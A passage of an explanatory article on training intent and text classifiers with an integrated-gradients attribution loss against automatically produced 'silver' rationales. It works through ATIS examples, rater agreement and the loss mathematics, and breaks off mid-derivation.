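# Training text classifiers with an attribution loss on silver rationales: effects on accuracy, explanations and rare classes

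## Text classifiers, word-level explanations and the idea of training on them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one class from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or toxic or harmless for forum comments. Developers usually train one on correctly labelled texts, adjusting the program until its outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which words the outputs should depend on, so a classifier can be right because of the word a person would point to or because of another word that happened to appear in the same texts.

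Since 2007 researchers have tried to narrow this down by marking the words in each training text that justify its label. These marked words are called rationales. Human annotators produce gold rationales, and programs produce silver ones using rules, statistics or another model. Training then adds a second penalty to the usual one, and it grows when the words that drive the classifier's output differ from the marked words. Silver rationales are appealing because human marking is slow and expensive. It is less clear whether they improve the classifiers or only make the explanations look better.

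Most studies of this kind of training have dealt with tasks such as hate speech or sentiment, and few with intent classification, which means identifying what a user wants from a chatbot or voice assistant. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested silver rationales on this task in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*. One of their example requests, "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver", has the label "meal", but a classifier trained on many more airline requests may answer "airline".

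### From a request to a label

The request belongs to the domain of ATIS (Air Travel Information System), a collection of spoken questions about flights, fares, airlines and ground transport. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) dates the collection to 1990 and gives an average request length of about 11 words.

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, an embedding, and combines the embeddings over one or more layers. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher logit means a stronger vote for that class. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

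$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose that only three classes exist, and that the meal request produces logits of 2.0 for airline, 1.0 for meal and 0.5 for flight. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the classifier answers airline. The cross-entropy loss measures how bad that is:

$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For the meal request, the loss is about 1.46. It would have been about 0.11 if the network had given meal a probability of 0.9.

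Training calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, would affect the loss, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_c - y_c$. This is −0.77 for meal and +0.63 for airline, so the next step raises the meal logit and lowers the airline logit. But these derivatives don't determine which word should produce the change, and "meal", "options" or "Denver" could each do so.

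How serious this is depends partly on what the network encodes before it is trained on travel requests. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over neighbouring words and keeps each filter's strongest response. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used a CNN with filters spanning two, three or four words and gave every word a random initial embedding. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates a running memory after each one. If either network is trained from scratch, everything it encodes about the word "meal" comes from the labelled texts.

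BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text. BERT learns to fill in hidden words and GPT-2 to predict the next one. Pretraining teaches the models a good deal about how words such as "meal" and "dinner" are related. Fine-tuning then adds a new layer of logits and continues the training on labelled requests. This takes little time. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya ran through the training data twice for BERT, compared with five times for their LSTM and ten for their CNN. They also took much smaller steps with BERT, using an initial learning rate of 0.00004 instead of the 0.001 they used for the other two.

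All of these models are small by current standards, and a large language model can now label a request from a plain instruction. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya justify using small models on grounds of cost and response time. They argue that small firms can't afford in-house models like GPT-4 for their chatbots, while an LSTM or BERT responds efficiently. They give no prices or timings, and GPT-4 is an old comparison by now, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that one model. A chatbot has to classify every message it receives, and a small classifier produces its logits in a single pass through a small network. Rationales add no computation to that pass, because only training requires them, as Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) note in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*.

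### What marking "meal" is supposed to do

The classes in ATIS are very unbalanced. *Continuous representations of intents for dialogue systems* (2021) lists 3,666 flight requests, 157 airline requests and 6 meal requests among the 4,966 in its training set. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all requests, and the six meal requests make up roughly 0.12% of the terms in that average, so a classifier can do badly on all six and still have a low average loss. The word "airlines" is also a useful clue to the much larger airline class. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya attribute the wrong answer to this combination of frequent words and a frequent class.

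They pair the meal request with "Find me an airline with a meal facility", whose label is airline. Both sentences mention a meal and an airline. No fixed list of important words can separate them, because "meal" is the reason for the label in one and a side detail in the other.

The meal sentence may not match the original ATIS request. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, contains an ATIS request with the same label that reads "what are my meal options from boston to denver", without "on airlines". If that is the original wording, the misleading word "airlines" was added later, and the sentence is better treated as an illustration than as a record of an error. The weakness it illustrates is still real, since the BERT model that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya fine-tuned on ATIS missed most of the meal requests in the test set.

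To see which words are responsible for an output, researchers compute an attribution, which scores each word or token by how much it contributed. Integrated gradients, the method that matters most here, adds up the output's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Some researchers instead use a transformer's attention weights, which determine how strongly it mixes information from each token into the others.

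An attribution can show where a classifier goes wrong, but it doesn't provide a way to fix the fault. For example, Liu and Avci's baseline classifier for toxic comments gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay".

A rationale can be written as a list of numbers the same length as the attribution, with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for the rest, so a program can compare the two position by position. The attribution loss penalises the distance between them. Joint training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus the attribution loss multiplied by a weight, lambda, which sets how much the rationale influences training.

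For the meal request, a rationale that marks only "meal" sets a target of 1 for that word and 0 for the other ten. A network that relies mostly on "airlines" now incurs a penalty for the misplaced attribution as well as for any wrong label, so it can learn even from a request that it already classifies correctly. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, described the benefit as a shortcut through the problem of "credit assignment". Many features of a text could be responsible for its label, and finding the right ones normally takes much more training data than the six requests here.

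Of course the marks have to be good. A program that marked "airlines" in this request would push the classifier further into its mistake.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Suppose joint training works, and the attribution for the meal request now peaks on "meal". One might conclude that the model's attributions are plausible or that they are faithful, which are different properties. Plausibility is how well the attributions agree with a rationale, and faithfulness is how well they reflect what the model's output depends on.

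Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with one that is accurate about the model. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also point to systems that learn to write explanations by imitating human ones. Their explanations will probably sound sensible, but nothing in the training ties them to how the prediction was made.

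Joint training raises a similar concern. The attribution loss directly rewards agreement with the rationale, so higher plausibility after such training is roughly what one should expect. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can lower the attribution loss by changing the scores that the loss measures, while its decisions still depend on the same words as before. For the meal request, "meal" would get a high score, but the output would still depend on "airlines".

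Silver rationales take the measurement of plausibility a further step away from human judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya measure it by agreement with words marked by a program, which fits that definition only to the extent that people would have marked the same words.

### How the idea developed

The approach began with human annotations and support vector machines, a much simpler kind of classifier than neural networks. Zaidan and colleagues had an annotator highlight the phrases in film reviews that justified a positive or negative verdict. They then deleted a highlighted phrase from each review to make a weaker copy, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also suggested asking for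 rationales only in the rarer classes, where data is scarcest. In *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) used an off-the-shelf opinion detector to mark the same reviews. Accuracy was 91.78% with the automatic marks, 91.61% with the human marks and 88.56% with none. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) extended the idea to neural networks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They left the training examples unchanged and instead added a penalty to the loss for large gradients on parts of the input annotated as irrelevant. In one test they added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch gave away the digit in training but was random in the test, and accuracy fell to 55%, from 96% on the ordinary images. With the penalty on the patches, the network recovered its ordinary accuracy.

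Penalising gradients can teach a network what to ignore, but Ross and colleagues did not try to make the relevant gradients large because they had no way of knowing how large these should be. Liu and Avci avoided this problem by setting target values for integrated gradients. A target of 0 for words that name identity groups lowered the toxicity probability of "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141. When the classifier had only part of the training data, setting the target to 1 for known toxic words improved it. Other researchers apply the same idea to attention weights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses words marked by people, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements that method and an older one. Earlier attention-based studies had mixed results, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025). Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya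 kept Liu and Avci's loss, with small changes, but replaced the fixed word list with separate targets for each request. A program derives these targets from the sentence's grammar, roughly by selecting the main verb and the words that depend on it. The two researchers marked about 21,000 requests this way from ATIS and from SNIPS, a second collection that spreads its examples evenly over seven intents, from booking a restaurant to playing music.

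## How silver rationales are produced and checked

The program that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya use to mark requests is based on the observation that the main verb usually names an action and its object names what the action is about. In "Set up an alarm for 9 AM tomorrow", the words "set" and "alarm" are enough to identify the intent. Changing the verb, as in "delete all the alarms", or the object, as in "Set up a meeting for 9 AM tomorrow", changes the intent.

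### The rules, step by step

A dependency parser first turns the request into a tree, in which every word except one hangs from the word it modifies or completes. The program takes its trees from Stanford CoreNLP, a software package for grammatical analysis, and the package's OpenIE component picks out the main predicate. This is usually the main verb, but a request such as "Ground Transportation at Baltimore airport" has no verb, which is why the rules refer to a predicate. The program then does the following:

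1. It marks the main predicate.
2. It marks the predicate's subject, direct object, open complement and obliques. An open complement is a second verb without a subject of its own, like "fly" in "I need to fly". An oblique is a noun attached to the verb, usually by a preposition, like "playlist" in "Add this item to a playlist". Obliques only count if they are common nouns, which excludes most place names.
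3. It marks any noun that forms a compound with a word from step 2, unless that noun is a proper noun. This adds "television" to "watch" and "show" in a question about where to watch a television show.
4. It removes stopwords, which are very common words such as "I", "what" and "are", using a list from the programming library NLTK.

In "I need to fly from Atlanta to Denver", the main predicate is "need", its subject is "I" and its open complement is "fly". "Atlanta" and "Denver" depend on "fly", which puts them one level too deep for step 2, and they would have failed the test for obliques anyway because they are proper nouns. The sentence has no compounds. Removing the stopword "I" leaves "need" and "fly". Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya concede that "need" explains little, and they included open complements to pick up words like "fly".

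The rules also handle the two requests about meals and airlines, at least when applied by hand to a standard parse. "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver" yields "meal options", because "airlines" modifies "options" and the program skips such modifiers. "Find me an airline with a meal facility" yields "find airline". But the second result depends on the parser attaching "with a meal facility" to "airline", which has always been a difficult kind of attachment for parsers. If the parser attached the phrase to "find" instead, "facility" would become an oblique and the rationale would grow to "find airline meal facility".

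ATIS and SNIPS already come with word-level labels called slots, which identify the details a chatbot needs to carry out a request, such as the departure city or the name of a playlist. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya decided against using slots as rationales, partly because changing a slot's value can leave the intent unchanged, as when Pittsburgh is replaced with another city in "Show me the flights from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles on Thursday". Slots can also miss the word that determines the intent. In "which airlines fly from Boston to Washington DC via other cities", the slots cover Boston, Washington and DC but not "airlines", which distinguishes this intent from the similar ones for flights and aircraft. The researchers acknowledge, though, that slots hint at the intent in some requests.

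They use the same substitution test to exclude adjectives, since replacing "cheapest" with "costliest" doesn't change the fact that the user is requesting a flight. Applied consistently, the test would also remove many of the verbs. "Show", "list" and "need" all introduce flight requests in their examples, and swapping one for another doesn't change the intent. The verb is much more informative in SNIPS, where the intents include booking a restaurant and adding to a playlist.

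Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya give the number of marked requests as 21,000 in some places and 20,000 in another. The sizes they list for the training, development and test sets add up to 20,355. Rationales average 4.2 words in ATIS and 3.4 in SNIPS.

### What the human check measured

To check the marks, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya hired three raters, two doctoral candidates in linguistics and one person with a master's degree in English. The raters saw only the marked words of each request, for example "watch television show", and chose an intent from a list of classes with short definitions and some examples. They rated 200 requests, spread evenly over the classes, though it is unclear whether this means 200 per dataset or 200 in total. The reported average accuracy was 96.3% for ATIS and 97.8% for SNIPS.

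The researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of rater pairs that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.67 for ATIS and 0.74 for SNIPS, values commonly interpreted as substantial agreement.

These kappas are too low to be consistent with the accuracies. Two raters can disagree only if at least one is wrong. If each is wrong on 3.7% of the ATIS requests, a pair can disagree on at most 7.4% and must agree on at least 92.6%. With 21 equally common intents, chance agreement is about 0.048, so kappa should be at least 0.92. The same calculation for SNIPS, with seven intents, gives at least 0.95.

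The kappas also limit how accurate individual raters could have been. A value of 0.67 means that pairs of raters agreed on about 69% of the ATIS requests, so the average rater was right on at most 84% of them. For SNIPS the limit is about 89%. The most likely explanation for the higher published accuracies is that they come from a majority vote, although Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya don't mention one. When two raters are right and the third is wrong, the majority answer is still correct, but two of the three pairs disagree. If the accuracies do come from a vote, a single reader given only the marked words would do far better than guessing but would misidentify at least one ATIS request in seven, well short of 96.3% accuracy.

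The check also used a sample spread evenly over classes, so errors on flight requests would weigh much more heavily in the full dataset than they did in the check. Flight requests make up 632 of the 876 ATIS test requests in the researchers' class-by-class results, but only about one in 21 of a balanced sample. On ATIS, the raters most often confused flight with airline and flight with flight time.

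Even a perfect score would only have shown that the marked words are enough for a person to name the intent. Other words might be enough too. Someone who knew the ATIS classes and saw only "from Atlanta to Denver", with "need" and "fly" removed, would probably still guess flight. The raters also never marked any words themselves, so the check doesn't measure how closely the silver rationales match human ones. A classifier may also be able to predict the intent without the words that helped the raters.

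Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used a more informative design for court cases. One legal expert marked the passages that supported the outcome in ten cases, and two programs extracted passages from the same ten. A second expert then judged whether each of the 30 sets of passages supported the outcome and whether it was sufficient to reach it. The human marks provide a reference point for the programs' results. A similar comparison would have been easy to add for ATIS and SNIPS by showing raters some full requests, some with human-marked words and some with randomly chosen words.

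### Where the rules fail

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya examined the requests that their raters got wrong. "Show me all the Lufthansa flights between Philadelphia and Denver" is a flight request, but two of the three raters who saw its rationale, "show Lufthansa flights", chose airline. Under the published rules, the rationale should not have included "Lufthansa", because it is a proper noun in a compound. ATIS commonly circulates in lower case, so the software may have mistaken "lufthansa" for a common noun. This is a guess, but it would help explain why ATIS rationales average 4.2 words when the worked examples here have only two or three. If it is right, other names have probably been left in rationales too.

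The second failure is "Find me the song called The Budapest Beacon", which is labelled in SNIPS as a search for a creative work. The rules reduce it to "Find song", and all three raters chose playing music. The researchers argue that such requests might be impossible to classify even from the full text, and conclude that the marks are of high quality. That is too generous, because the raters never saw the full text, and the full Lufthansa request, with its two cities, reads quite clearly as a question about flights.

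A more worrying case is the request "At the Charlotte airport, how many different types of aircraft are there for us?", which the researchers use for a different purpose. The label is aircraft, but a BERT model fine-tuned on ATIS relies on "airport" and chooses the airport class. The researchers say that any explanation of the label has to include "aircraft". On a standard parse, however, the subject is "types" and "aircraft" only modifies it, so the program would skip "aircraft" and mark "airport", which is a common-noun oblique. The published marks for this sentence may differ, since parsers vary in how they treat phrases like "types of". But a training request with this structure could easily end up with a rationale that reinforces the model's mistake instead of correcting it.

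Part of the trouble is that the rules don't use the label. "Find song" is the rationale whether the dataset assigns the request to searching for a work or to playing music. The program can therefore mark unlabelled requests, and the rationale can't simply give away the label. But the program has no basis for choosing "aircraft" over "airport" when the label is aircraft. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya list this as a limitation.

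They also warn that the method may not carry over to other languages, because the rules depend on parts of speech and grammatical relations, which differ between languages. German, for example, writes the equivalent of "meal options" as a single word, so there would be no separate word for "meal" to mark. In English, too, the parser has to handle fragments and misspellings, which are common in messages to chatbots. The published check doesn't test these separately.

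### Other automatic sources

The simplest alternative to grammar as a source of silver rationales is a word list, such as the toxic words and identity terms that Liu and Avci used. A list is quick to make and easy to inspect, but it gives a word the same attribution target in every text. Yessenalina and colleagues' opinion detector was more flexible. It worked well on film reviews, where words of praise and complaint are a good guide to the verdict, but intent classes have no equally general vocabulary.

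Another option is tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard statistic for finding the distinctive words of a text. For a word $w$ in a text $d$, it is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. A program can then mark the few words with the highest scores. In a request of 11 words nearly every word occurs once, so the ranking depends almost entirely on rarity. With natural logarithms, a word found in 10 of 4,478 training requests scores about 6.1, and a word found in 3,000 of them scores about 0.4. This would favour "meal" over "flights", which is useful in a meal request. It would also favour "Lufthansa" and the names of small cities, exactly the kind of detail that Pimparkhede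 and Bhattacharyya wanted to leave out. Like their rules, plain tf-idf makes no use of the label.

Silver rationales can also come from an earlier model. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes the usual procedure as training a classifier on the dataset, computing integrated gradients for every training text, and using the scores as targets in a later round of training. These targets reflect the label, but they also pass on the first model's biases, such as a reliance on "airlines" in the meal request.

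A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. The same study applied LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the output among the words by a rule from game theory, to the predictions of large language models on Banking77, a dataset of online banking requests. Their scores had a correlation of 0.8, so combining them would add little. Both methods gave high scores to words closely associated with the correct class, but some classes shared many of their top words, and these tended to be the classes that an ordinarily trained classifier already confused. For example, marking "set" and "alarm" in requests to set an alarm could mislead a classifier when a user wants to check an alarm. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's grammar rules have an advantage in this case because they would normally keep the verb "check". The study's remedy is to list the possible classes in the prompt, so that words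 that distinguish them get higher scores.

Research on attention weights has also used other targets. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) mention attention patterns from large pretrained models, such as attending to the next or previous token, and similarity scores between words. These targets are not close to being reasons for a label, but they can still be useful in training. The same researchers often got similar gains from randomly selected words and from human rationales.

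Sometimes a program can collect silver rationales from marks that people made for another purpose. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) did this with 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. The task was to predict from the facts of a case which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claimed had been violated. Each judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs, and the court later refers back to some of them with phrases such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4". The researchers found these references with regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and used the cited paragraphs as silver rationales.

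They also compared the silver rationales with gold ones, which Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya did not do. A lawyer with experience of the court marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 of the test cases. The silver rationales were incomplete, covering 31% of the paragraphs on average, while the lawyer's covered 36%. They also included paragraphs that the lawyer didn't consider support for the allegation but that judges cite for technical reasons, such as a statement that a national court had rejected the applicant's claims.

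Despite these differences, Chalkidis and colleagues found that five methods for selecting paragraphs ranked in the same order whether they were scored against silver or gold rationales. This holds for their main measure, the share of a method's top k paragraphs that belong to the rationale, where k is the number of paragraphs in the rationale. On their other measure, F1, the last two methods change places. The matching order is weak evidence, because the gaps between neighbouring methods are mostly smaller than the variation between training runs. Still, it suggests that imperfect rationales may be good enough to compare methods on average, even when they are wrong about individual cases. The silver rationales were less useful as training targets. Scored against the lawyer's marks, a model trained to match the silver rationales got 51.4, while a model whose only extra penalty controlled how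 many paragraphs it selected got 51.9.

### Marks from large language models

The obvious way to produce silver rationales today is to ask a large language model for them. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya decided against this because the explanations might be unreliable, but they didn't test any. Others have since compared language models' rationales with human ones, and how closely they match depends heavily on the task.

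Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark words in sentences from film reviews and in ungrammatical sentences from a linguistics dataset. He refined the instructions using 30 human-marked examples per task. On film reviews, the best of seven prompts reached an F1 score of 0.69 against the human marks, while random marking scored 0.26 on the test set. The model found 77% of the words that people had marked, but only 58% of its marks matched theirs, so it tended to mark too much. For the grammar task, the paper reports a score of 0.81 in one place and 0.88 in another. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because there were so few examples and the prompts were tuned to them.

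Smaller, downloadable models also do reasonably well on short texts. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four of them, including Gemma3 and Qwen3 in a later version of the study. They measured agreement between model and human rationales with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film-review sentences. On long news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on which warning sign the model had to look for. On claims about climate change it was 0.12 to 0.24, but the human annotators averaged only 0.36 with one another. People disagree about what counts as a reason, which limits how closely any model can match them.

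The evidence a model quotes also tends to match human evidence less well when its label is wrong. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to quote the evidence for their answers on five datasets. When GPT-4's label was right, its F1 score against human evidence ranged from 0.37 on health claims to 0.85 on personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. When its label was wrong, the Wikipedia score fell to 0.15. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because annotators only marked evidence in comments they considered attacks, so a model that mistakes a harmless comment for an attack will quote words where people marked none. On reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.71 to 0.59.

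Developers normally have the correct labels when they produce silver rationales, so they can check for this problem. Mihaila kept only the sentences for which Claude's label matched the correct one. This removes many bad marks, but it also removes the texts that were hardest for the language model, and a small classifier may need the most help with those. A developer could keep them by giving the model the label recorded as correct and asking only for the words that support it, but the model might then justify a label that is wrong.

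Two studies of related marking tasks suggest that a gap remains between models and people. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had language models mark translation errors, propaganda techniques and problems in automatically written texts. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, although they made errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers and cost a fraction as much. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the marks from two rounds of human annotators overlapped with an F1 score of 0.45, while four language models scored 0.30 or 0.31 against the human marks. Finding translation errors is a different task from explaining a label, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would mark the words that explain the label of "I need to fly from Atlanta to Denver".

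None of these studies covers intent classification. Requests to a chatbot are short, like the film-review sentences on which language models did fairly well, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old. So a current model would probably mark "aircraft" in the question about Charlotte airport, which the grammar rules seem to miss. But we can't tell which source is closer to human judgment overall without human marks for at least a sample of ATIS and SNIPS.

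## How the attribution loss is computed and trained

Joint training compares an attribution for each word with the rationale. At every step, the training program has to recompute the attributions and work out how a small change in each parameter would affect them, so slow methods such as LIME are unattractive. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya use integrated gradients, as Liu and Avci did before them.

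### Integrated gradients

The simplest score for a word is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the word's embedding changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where this score fails. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the input alone raised the output. Similarly, a word that settled a confident classifier's decision can have a tiny gradient, because the derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99.

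Their solution is to start from a neutral input, called the baseline, and add up the gradients on the way to the real input. For text, the baseline can be a row of embeddings that consist only of zeros. With output $F$, real input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution of the $i$-th input number is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

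Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. A word's embedding has many numbers (128 in Liu and Avci's network), and the word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of these numbers.

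In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points on the path:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Both Liu and Avci and Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya use 50 points, within the range of 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues mention.

The property that matters most for training is completeness. The attributions add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline:

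$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. If the probability of the meal class is 0.05 for the baseline and 0.95 for the meal request, the eleven attributions add up to 0.90. A score of 0.60 for "meal" means this word accounts for two thirds of the rise, and a negative score for "airlines" means it lowered the probability.

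The sum of the attributions depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, while Liu and Avci describe one that represents uncertainty. With 21 classes, the two give similar sums, because an undecided classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.05. With two classes, an undecided classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, so the attributions for a clearly toxic comment would add up to at most 0.5 if the baseline represents uncertainty.

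### One training step

The joint loss adds the squared distances between attributions $a_i$ and targets $t_i$ to the cross-entropy:

$$L^{\text{joint}} = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c + \lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

Take the 11-word meal request, for which the grammar rules mark "meal" and "options". As before, suppose that only three classes exist and that the classifier gives the correct one, meal, a probability of 0.23. Suppose also that the baseline gives each class 0.33, and that the attributions for the meal class are 0.10 for "meal", 0.02 for "options", −0.25 for "airlines" and 0.03 for the other eight words together. They add up to −0.10, as completeness requires. One training step then goes as follows:

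1. The network processes the request, and the program calculates the cross-entropy, which is 1.46.
2. The program creates 50 blends of the baseline and the request, computes the gradient of the meal probability at each, and averages them to get the attributions.
3. It compares these with the targets. The squared distances are 0.81 for "meal", 0.96 for "options" and 0.06 for "airlines", and the other words add almost nothing. The attribution loss is about 1.83.
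4. It adjusts the parameters to lower the joint loss.

The last step is more demanding than in ordinary training. The attributions are themselves computed from gradients, so the program has to compute gradients of gradients.

The derivative of the attribution loss with respect to each attribution is $2(a_i - t_i)$, which is −1.80 for "meal", −1.96 for "options" and −0.50 for "airlines". All three are negative, so the step raises all three attributions, and "airlines" counts less against the meal class. By completeness, higher attributions mean a higher probability for meal, so in this example the attribution loss pushes that probability in the same direction as the cross-entropy does.

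### Liu and Avci's choices

Liu and Avci applied this loss to the probability that a comment is toxic, and only to the words on their lists. Their formula sets the target of an unlisted word to its current attribution, so the word adds nothing to the loss. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya instead give every unmarked word a target of 0. This constraint is stronger, and riskier with silver rationales. If the grammar rules skip "aircraft" in the question about Charlotte airport, the loss pushes that word's attribution towards zero.

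They also treated the blended embeddings as constants when they differentiated the attribution loss. This loss therefore adjusts the rest of the network but not the embeddings, which change only through the cross-entropy. They did this partly for speed and partly because differentiating through the blending would break the guarantees of integrated gradients. They don't explain the second reason further, but they probably mean that the chain rule would multiply each gradient by $\alpha$. For a linear function, every attribution would then be half its proper size, and completeness would fail.

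On one V100 graphics card, training took 1 minute with the ordinary loss and 30 minutes with the joint loss. With 10 points on the path instead of 50, it took 6 minutes, so the time is almost proportional to the number of points. Liu and Avci don't report how well the 10-point version performed. They also tried training a classifier first and then adding the attribution loss for two more passes through the data, which worked slightly less well than using it throughout.

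Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya used 50 points for all their models, including BERT, and give no training times. Two passes through the 13,084 SNIPS training requests would require about 1.3 million gradient computations on blended inputs, not counting the gradients of gradients.

### Targets that cannot all be met

If the output is a probability, completeness prevents the attributions from matching their targets when a rationale has several words. The probability can rise by at most 1 between the baseline and the real input, so the attributions add up to at most 1. A rationale with four marked words, about the average for ATIS, has targets that add up to 4.

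The lowest loss that completeness allows is easy to calculate. Let $n$ be the number of words, $k$ the number of marked words and $S$ the sum of the attributions. The squared loss is smallest when every word misses its target by the same amount:

$$a_i = t_i - \frac{k - S}{n}, \qquad L_{\min} = \frac{(k - S)^2}{n}$$

For an 11-word request with four marked words and $S = 1$, the minimum is $(4-1)^2/11$, or about 0.82. At this minimum, each marked word has an attribution of about 0.73 and each of the other seven has about −0.27. The attributions add up to 1, but it is strange for a classifier to count every unmarked word against the correct label.

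A classifier that depends equally on the four marked words and not at all on the rest has attributions of 0.25 for each marked word and 0 elsewhere, which is presumably what the developer wanted. Its attribution loss is $4 \times 0.75^2 = 2.25$, nearly three times the minimum. Training on the squared loss would therefore move the network away from this pattern, even if the network never reaches the minimum.

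Liu and Avci's scheme doesn't have this strict conflict, because it doesn't penalize the attributions of unlisted words. Even so, their targets of 1 were hard to reach. With 5% or 10% of the training data, the toxic words they report had average attributions between 0.29 and 0.68.

The usual remedy is to divide the targets by the number of marked words. Each of the four words then has a target of 0.25, the targets add up to 1, and the classifier that depends equally on all four has a loss of zero. Ferreira and colleagues do this for attention weights. Jayaram and Allaway (2021), in *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, also divide the attributions by their own sum, so that the loss compares only each word's share of the total. This wouldn't work well for raw integrated gradients, because positive and negative scores can add up to almost zero, and dividing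 by such a sum would produce very large values. Jayaram and Allaway avoid this problem because their scores are never negative.

Logits have no upper limit, so four attributions of 1 are possible if the output is a logit. But Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya don't say whether their output is a logit or a probability.

### Averaging over the classes

Each of the 21 ATIS intents has its own output and its own set of attributions. Liu and Avci's formula for several classes compares each class's attributions with that class's targets, squares the differences and then adds them up over the classes. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya average the attributions over the $C$ classes before comparing them with the targets:

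$$a_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} a_i^j$$

Taken literally, this equation defeats the purpose of the loss. Suppose the outputs are softmax probabilities. They add up to 1 for every input, so their gradients must cancel:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j = 0$$

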